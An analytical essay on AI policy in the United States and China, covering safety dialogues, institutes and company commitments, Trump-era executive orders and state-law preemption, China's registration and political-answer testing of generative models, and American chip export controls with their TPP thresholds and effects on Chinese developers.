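*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares what each country's government and companies say about AI. The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and read them in the original languages. They tagged 430 passages by the risks and governance methods mentioned. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each topic and discussed their disagreements. "Strong" meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that most of it pointed to different understandings or priorities.

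The documents agreed more about the risks of AI than about how to govern it. Among eight categories of risk, overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about them, weak on privacy and moderate on the rest. Among methods of governance, overlap was strong only on using AI to improve safety and on consulting outside experts and other interested groups. Both countries wanted developers to test models, but their views on legal liability, risk assessment, disclosure and controls on data and compute had little in common.

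The label "moderate" covered some large differences. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told officials to consider how much a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons compared with existing sources such as the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed that information as prohibited content alongside gambling and pornography. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a 2024 safety standard but removed the mention from a later draft. The two governments also made developers report different things. Biden's order covered general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, while China required services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their algorithms.

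Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics that the two countries could usefully discuss, and their method can't show that either influenced the other. They left out international declarations, through which much of the influence probably passed. Their American sample also relies heavily on the Biden order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. They did find one direct channel in a Tencent white paper on AI governance, which discussed American developers' model evaluations, so at least one large Chinese company was reading the American work closely.

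China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects to the idea of convergence, in response to Singer's description of "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. It argues that the Party's political goals restrict what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This is a good reason not to count every Chinese safety rule as a step towards the Western position. The argument applies less well to the red lines and the Shanghai framework, whose Chinese authors were working on the same dangers as their foreign colleagues.

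### What Chinese developers do in practice

By November 2025 all five American developers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework. The institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By contrast, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their Seoul pledges when AI Frontiers reviewed them in 2025, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Critics said later that year that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy, and that DeepSeek had documented no safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model. DeepSeek may have run tests that it did not publish.

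The criticism was largely right about commercial developers in 2025, but it would be wrong about China as a whole, because Shanghai AI Lab had published a framework and test results, and state-affiliated bodies were testing other organisations' models. In July 2025 CAICT released assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to the newsletter ChinAI, CAICT rated nine medium risk and four lower, and it reports most of its test results without naming the models. Without the names, it is difficult for customers or foreign researchers to hold a particular company to its promises.

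Chinese testing has since moved closer to the dangers that worried Yao. CAICT found in late 2025 that most of the coding models it examined lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports. But CAICT gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, and a major state-backed testing institution extended its benchmark to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

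In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that some companies had also begun to act: Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had created a safety department, and the developer of the Kimi models had restricted their use for cyber offence. It is not clear that any leading commercial developer in China had published a full safety policy by then. The reported measures are narrower than such a policy, and a company can reverse them without breaking a public promise.

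The gap with the West is also uneven. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the top three companies and a lower group that included Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as the American companies xAI and Meta. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and the French developer Mistral, even though xAI had told the institute the year before that it had put most of its published framework into effect. A published policy is therefore limited evidence of a company's overall record, and a company can lack one without ignoring safety.

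Chinese regulators still put most of their effort into issues other than frontier safety. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, observers at the Shanghai conference said that the authorities remained focused on politically sensitive content and that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules. Several blamed American chip restrictions for leaving laboratories with less compute for testing. That may be partly true, but laboratories need very little compute to write and publish a safety policy.

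### American, British and international influence

The US government played a smaller part in this spread than the pairing of American and Chinese institutions suggests. Britain invited China to Bletchley and commissioned the international scientific report on which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin served as senior advisers. CnAISDA's launch document describes the work of safety institutes as evaluation, research and setting standards, a description that Singer and colleagues trace to the functions the British institute announced in 2023. CnAISDA's network structure follows Canada, France and India, which had also spread the task among existing organisations, rather than the United States, which had set up a new, free-standing institute.

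American influence came mainly from outside government. Yao had spent most of his career at American universities, the extinction statement came from a Californian non-profit, and American companies had written several of the safety frameworks that Chinese researchers studied. Private foundations paid for much of the unofficial contact, so it could continue when US policy changed. According to China Focus, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum were still meeting Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026 to compare rules for frontier AI.

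The timing of CnAISDA also counts against the view that Beijing was simply following Washington. Trump had revoked Biden's order three weeks before, and at the Paris summit Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. If China had been following the White House in February 2025, it would have had good reason to drop the project. Chinese experts had begun planning it while the American institute was prominent, so earlier American policy probably helped make a national institute seem normal. But after the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name, China issued the second round of company commitments and two more versions of its governance framework.

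The mechanism looks most like emulation. Chinese experts wanted an institute soon after the British and American ones opened, before either had much of a record to learn from, and a gap between signing pledges and carrying them out is typical of emulation. Competition for international standing explains why the government agreed. The scientists had worried about the technology before the summits began, and the foreign institutes were useful to them mainly as a precedent to cite to the government.

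## How each country's rules affect the other's willingness to regulate

Rivalry can also keep a government from adopting a policy. Beijing gave up little by setting up CnAISDA, its counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, because CnAISDA imposes no requirements on Chinese developers. Binding rules are a harder choice because companies that must test their models or wait for permission to release them may lose time to foreign companies that don't have to. A government that expects this may weaken a rule or drop it.

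A government's fear of falling behind is a weaker argument against regulation if its rival doesn't actually regulate less. This weakens the American argument, because China has had binding AI rules since 2022, while the United States still has no general AI law.

### China as a reason for American restraint

American executives were warning about China well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told Congress that if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay from about 2023, finds the same warning in debates on privacy and breaking up large technology companies. It also quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

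President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some developers to test their models and report to the government, according to the law firm Linklaters' briefing *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order, with the stated purpose of letting the United States "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence" (reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database).

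David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He cited R1, a model that DeepSeek released the day Trump revoked the order. R1 can hardly have caused a decision made the same day, so Sacks was justifying the revocation after the fact. China had in any case been requiring its own developers to test their models before release since 2023.

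China was less prominent in the official case for overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump tried to act without Congress, ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later described the aim as sparing companies "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The industry's main lobbyists also cited cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade association's estimate, based on its own assumptions, that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion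 through 2035.

This campaign has had limited success. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same month, despite the trade association's request for a veto. By late November, the leading House bill was being rewritten to preserve stricter state laws, and Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

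The best-documented case of concern about China holding back US regulation is from May 2026. Trump was due to sign an order under which developers could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. He called off the ceremony on 21 May, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he also said the order "could have been a blocker".

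Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all called the president to object. According to PYMNTS, Musk publicly denied pressing for the order to be shelved. Sacks, who had left his post in March, reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work as a licensing system and that a later president could make testing compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the agencies would have tested, had indicated their support.

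Trump signed the order twelve days later. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* reports that it was almost identical to the shelved draft, except that the testing period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Concern about China delayed the order and probably shortened the tests, but it did not stop them. Sacks had argued in 2025 that China was too close for the United States to regulate, and Trump argued in 2026 that the American lead was too valuable to risk. If officials draw the same conclusion whether the country is ahead or nearly level, they are not weighing how much harm a particular rule would do.

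### How companies used the race argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, and three co-authors trace how technology companies came to use rivalry with China in their lobbying, from Zuckerberg's testimony to recent campaigns against AI laws. One of the co-authors set out much of their paper, then forthcoming, in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer in spring 2026. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about an AI race with China. Its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

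OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright limits on training data. According to a New Yorker report, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman had already told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge state project to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

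Companies have cited the rivalry between the United States and China to argue both for and against regulation, and the policies they support often match their commercial interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites it to support tighter controls on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Palantir and Scale AI cited it when they called for more military spending on AI, and both won large defence contracts.

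The research offers better evidence of how companies used the argument than of how much difference it made. The article acknowledges that some people who make the argument sincerely believe it. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, financed some of the organisations that shaped Biden's China policy, so it is not neutral in these disputes. The calls to Trump in May 2026 are stronger evidence of influence, because Sacks called on the day Trump cancelled the signing.

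### China's registration and testing rules

Chinese regulators began with recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on social media and shopping sites. The Cyberspace Administration worried that personalised feeds would displace the stories officials wanted people to read. Its rules took effect in March 2022 and led platforms to let users switch recommendations off. The rules also required platforms to spread "positive energy", which the Carnegie Endowment considers too vague to enforce. Rules on synthetic media such as deepfakes followed in January 2023, requiring providers to label AI-generated content and register users under their real names. Rules adopted in March 2025 require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

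The rules on generative AI have affected developers most. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs. No developer could have met that standard. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, published that July, adopted many of their suggestions.

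Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, describes what developers must do in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026):

1. A developer that wants to offer a model to the public registers it with the government.
2. The developer screens the data used for training, under a procedure similar to the one for the model's answers.
3. It puts thousands of questions to the model on sensitive political and social subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination.
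4. The model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly", meaning in a way the authorities accept. On a test of 2,000 questions, a model could give 200 unacceptable answers and still pass.
5. The developer waits for regulators to approve the release.

TC260, the standards committee that also wrote China's voluntary safety framework, worked out the detailed requirements. Regulators adapted the registry they had created for recommendation algorithms, so they didn't have to design a new system under pressure.

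### Whether the rules held China back

Sheehan uses China's experience to argue against the claim that a country which regulates AI will fall behind. When China's generative AI rules took effect in 2023, its best models were far behind American ones. Over the next few years Chinese companies closed much of the gap, under what he calls the world's most burdensome AI regulation. He does not credit the rules for this. He thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than regulation, and he counts top researchers and the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba among China's advantages. He also thinks Beijing regulated sensibly by issuing narrow rules quickly and revising them as officials learned.

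By May 2026, most estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind American ones. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* cites an estimate from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, and one from the research group Epoch AI that the gap averaged about seven months. Sheehan himself says that American companies had regained some of their lead during the previous year because they had more capital and computing power.

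Much of China's AI regulation governs models' output rather than their capabilities, which are the focus of American worries about frontier models. A Chinese developer may train as powerful a model as its chips allow, provided the model doesn't produce forbidden answers. China's experience is therefore poor evidence of what a country would lose by limiting training or withholding a model because it was too capable. It is better evidence about the delays Sacks feared, since those also come from checks before release.

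The rules did delay some Chinese companies, which waited several months for approval, possibly longer than the 90 days in Trump's first draft. Others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. China might have caught up sooner without the rules. But censorship and regulation also shielded Chinese developers from major Western competitors, so a late Chinese chatbot was less likely to lose its users to an American one, a protection that American companies don't have when their releases are delayed.

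Chinese officials also eased the rules to catch up. They softened the 2023 draft, postponed a comprehensive national AI law and gave the state's economic planning agency a larger role. Companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and Sheehan says experience has made enforcement more streamlined and reasonable. Even the relaxed rules were much heavier than anything Trump considered, though a critic could still attribute China's catching up to the relaxation. China's record therefore refutes the claim that mandatory checks before release must make a country uncompetitive, but it does not show that such checks impose little burden.

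### What the American order of June 2026 requires

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mainly about cybersecurity, and much of it concerns the defence of government systems and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. It leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

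The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model in development is a covered one, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In the text, the 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. Many accounts, including Sheehan's, describe them as running up to the public release.

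Section 3 does not require developers to take part, penalize them for refusing, or create any power to block a release. It also cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

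Some observers still doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it "voluntary in form" and points to the institutions behind it, while Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system. They have a point about practice, because the ban on licensing applies only to what officials do under Section 3, and the order leaves their other legal powers intact. Kahn cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, before any framework existed. In June the government also restricted foreign use of Anthropic's models. A developer that depends on official goodwill may not feel free to refuse a request for early access.

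The order says participation is voluntary, but the government has made it hard to judge how voluntary it is in practice. It finalised the framework in August but had not published it a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported, and Conner was still asking in October which models it covered. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some secrecy, because early knowledge of a model's cyber abilities could be strategically valuable to the government. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether any developer has declined to take part.

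### Whether the order owes anything to China

China was requiring tests before release three years before Trump's order, so the sequence would allow for borrowing. The details make it unlikely.

| | China's generative AI rules (2023) | American order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers offering a model to the public | Developers that choose to |
| What officials want to know | Whether answers and training data are acceptable | Whether the model has advanced cyber abilities |
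| Who sets the standard | A committee linked to the internet regulator | The director of the National Security Agency |
| Threshold | 90 percent acceptable answers | Set through classified tests |
| Consequence of failing | No approval for release | None in the order |

The two systems have little in common except the idea that officials should learn about a model before its release, and the United States had its own sources for that idea. Biden's order had included testing requirements, and CAISI was already evaluating models that companies shared voluntarily. When Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system in May 2026, he compared it to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The order does not mention China, and no American official appears to have cited Chinese testing as an example to follow.

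Mythos explains the timing much better. Anthropic limited the model's release because it feared that hackers could use it against critical infrastructure, and the administration wrote the first draft of the order soon afterwards. According to Scientific American (2026), Mythos partly inspired that draft, and the signed order's focus on cyber abilities fits this account. Trump's fear of losing the lead to China affected the order's length and strictness.

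### The same argument in Beijing

Geopolitechs, whose author has attended some of the unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that many Chinese experts believe China already has a fairly comprehensive system of AI governance. They ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework. Others say that if Washington is truly worried about frontier models, it should regulate its own companies first instead of racing ahead. Some suspect that the United States seeks mutual limits when its lead is small but prefers pressure when its lead is large.

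American experts usually reply that the United States does regulate AI, even though it has no comprehensive federal AI law. They point to SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and to existing federal rules on consumer protection and cybersecurity. The reply is accurate, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the Trump administration has been trying to override state laws.

The people Geopolitechs describes are experts and observers, not named officials, so their views are weak evidence of what the government would do. There is a little evidence that American policy has made it harder to argue for regulation in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting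 there said this made things very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails.

Beijing's softening of its generative AI rules and postponement of the national law in 2023 are the clearest evidence of restraint there. Officials were reacting to ChatGPT and a weak economy, while Washington was moving towards more oversight. Carnegie finds more broadly that Chinese leaders loosen control of technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. Consistent with that pattern, Beijing did not follow Trump in deregulating after he revoked Biden's order, and two months later, with DeepSeek's success fresh, it adopted the labelling rules. Chinese regulators seem to have paid more attention to how good American models were than to American regulation.

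## American controls on AI chips and China's response

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold back Chinese AI by controlling sales of advanced chips. Chinese developers have had less compute than they wanted, and some have said so publicly. Beijing has responded mainly by trying to depend less on American chips, and there is little sign that the controls have changed how it governs AI.

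### How the rules measure a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need a licence mainly by two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Many AI chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so TPP is roughly the same for both. If the results differ, the highest counts.

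The other number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only the parts of a chip made with advanced transistors count towards the area. Without this measure, a designer could split a powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the TPP limit.

The thresholds date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data-centre chip falls into the most sensitive group if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Below those limits, a less sensitive group covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Under the 2023 rule, the Bureau would normally refuse licences to export the most sensitive chips to China. Sellers of chips in the less sensitive group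 could instead notify the Bureau and wait 25 days to see whether it objected.

Nvidia's H100 and H20 illustrate the effect of these thresholds. The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips half the numbers. The rule counts performance without sparsity, so the figure used for TPP is 989.5 trillion. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion. Nvidia does not publish the H20's area, but analysts believe it uses the same piece of silicon as the H100.

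| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, in trillions | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP (operations × 16) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Area in square millimetres | 814 | 814 (assumed) |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Position under the 2023 thresholds | Top group | Below both groups |

The H20 stayed just under the Bureau's thresholds of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density. It has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster, at about 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. Neither threshold includes memory speed. That speed matters a lot when a model is answering users, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory. The H20 is therefore much better at running models than its TPP suggests.

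### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips and new controls on the equipment used to make them. The bureau justified the controls on military grounds, arguing that China could use the chips to develop advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on the chips could improve the designs of those weapons and systems.

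The 2022 thresholds combined processing performance with the speed at which a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections than the H100 but the same performance on the arithmetic used in AI. Chinese companies could buy it legally for about seven months in 2023. In October 2023 the Bureau replaced connection speed with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to make it harder for buyers to pass chips on to China.

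Later rules dealt with what China needed to make its own chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' briefing *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry, which is much broader than keeping chips from the military. A month later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging companies to check their customers more carefully. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had apparently made processors for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, without knowing that it was the real customer.

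The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, issued a week before President Biden left office, went furthest. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced models and of large groups of chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to wartime rationing. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy nothing, and the rest, including India, Poland and Israel, had national quotas. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a separate exception let each buyer import chips with up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of some closed models.

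The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying. Officials said it would burden American companies and insult dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-class. The older controls on China remained. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes two warnings that the Bureau issued at the same time. The first was that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American law, because Huawei might have made them with American technology. The second was that foreign companies that trained models for Chinese customers could face sanctions if the models might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

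### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement covered chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, addressing a weakness in the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July officials promised to grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China chips well below the best would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

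On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, and that AMD could sell its MI325X there, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory, which puts it in the group of chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security had called "of the greatest national security and foreign policy concern" in 2023. Its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, whose sale to China the administration had stopped eight months earlier.

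In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's chip, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. For each product, they may send China no more than half the number of units they have shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

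Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Biden's officials had intended the 2022 controls to deny China chips useful for advanced AI, while Trump's were willing to sell it powerful chips as long as the United States had better ones and more of them.

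### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), American rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. Under those rules, another company could still buy the chips for its data centre and rent them to Chinese customers.

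The rule released on 16 November 2026 and in force since 19 November is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 758 chips, close to the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. The rule counts linked data centres together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it also covers customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies, so a tenant from a third country cannot simply act as a front.

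National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the control can apply to chips delivered long ago if the data centre later starts renting them to a restricted company. If an operator refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must resolve this before shipping. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, which may help companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The US government considers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil likely routes for diversion, so shipments there now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company that reports its transactions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

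The rule also finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Like that rule, it addressed data centres outside China, but it dropped the national quotas, which had placed much of the burden on friendly countries. Its effect on Chinese developers was still unknown in early December. Data centres that already served them had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and officials had promised to consider applications case by case.

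### How much computing power China obtained

Legal sales remained large for years after the first controls. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that analysts at SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. A million H20s have the same total processing performance (TPP) as about 150,000 H100s, though they were more useful than that for running models.

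The Center for a New American Security, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most of those 140,000 chips were comparable to the H100, their total TPP was close to that of all the H20s in the SemiAnalysis forecast. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on court cases, sellers' claims and trade data. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network dealing in at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

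There is no comparable estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and the best evidence comes from individual cases. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a data centre in Indonesia. The arrangement was apparently legal. At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, it would have been about seven times the limit in the November 2026 rule.

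China's production of AI chips fell far short of its demand. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Huawei also had a stock of foreign-made parts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors before the deception came to light. Huawei's most advanced chip at the time used two of these processors, along with the kind of memory that Washington had restricted in December 2024. Huawei's output in 2025 therefore partly reflected earlier failures of enforcement, not just what Chinese factories could produce by themselves.

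DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s and described how it had organised the work to cope with their slower connections. A year later, in a paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less compute in training. These statements are good evidence that the controls constrained DeepSeek, but they also show that engineers could partly compensate, which helps explain how Chinese models stayed within a year of American ones.

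It is harder to say how far behind China would have been without the controls. American companies also had more capital, and Chinese companies bought many chips before each new rule took effect. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, but the estimates of a seven- or eight-month gap do not separate the effect of chips from that of other factors.

### Whether the controls encouraged open-weight models

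The controls may also have changed how Chinese companies develop AI. Developers who cannot count on American chips or online services have more reason to prefer open-weight models, which they can run on whatever hardware they have. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for such a response around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

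The researchers used data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to count how often developers "forked" a repository, or copied it into their own account. For each event, they compared forks of projects related to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, with forks in the week before. They then subtracted the change among American developers from the change among Chinese developers, a method called difference-in-differences. If interest in LLMs had grown by the same amount in both countries, the result would be zero.

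After the events, average weekly forks per 1,000 LLM projects rose by 143 among developers classed as Chinese and by 12 among those classed as American, a difference of 131. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly restricted access to advanced compute. In a further comparison, the researchers subtracted the same difference for projects unrelated to LLMs, to remove changes that affected all Chinese programming activity.

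The main weakness is how Jin and colleagues decided who was Chinese. They had no record of nationality, so they assigned forks made up to the seventeenth hour of the day to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time. If the researchers used those times unchanged, someone in New York who forked a project at ten in the morning would count as Chinese, as would nearly everyone who forked one during the European working day. The "Chinese" group also covers eighteen hours of the day, while the "American" group covers six. If the Chinese group had more forks to begin with, the same percentage growth in both groups would produce a larger increase in the Chinese one.

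The baseline week, just before the October 2022 rule, overlapped with China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would probably have risen afterwards even without the rule. The triple comparison should remove much of this effect, but the estimate of 0.131 does not include that correction. Forking a project is also easy, and the copy may never be used.

Jin and colleagues found a similar shift in research. After the 2022 controls, Chinese authors published more, relative to Americans, on subjects such as compressing models and running them on small devices. This fits DeepSeek's account of working around scarce chips. However, the comparison is based on the number of papers, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so it does not show that researchers devoted a larger share of their effort to efficiency.

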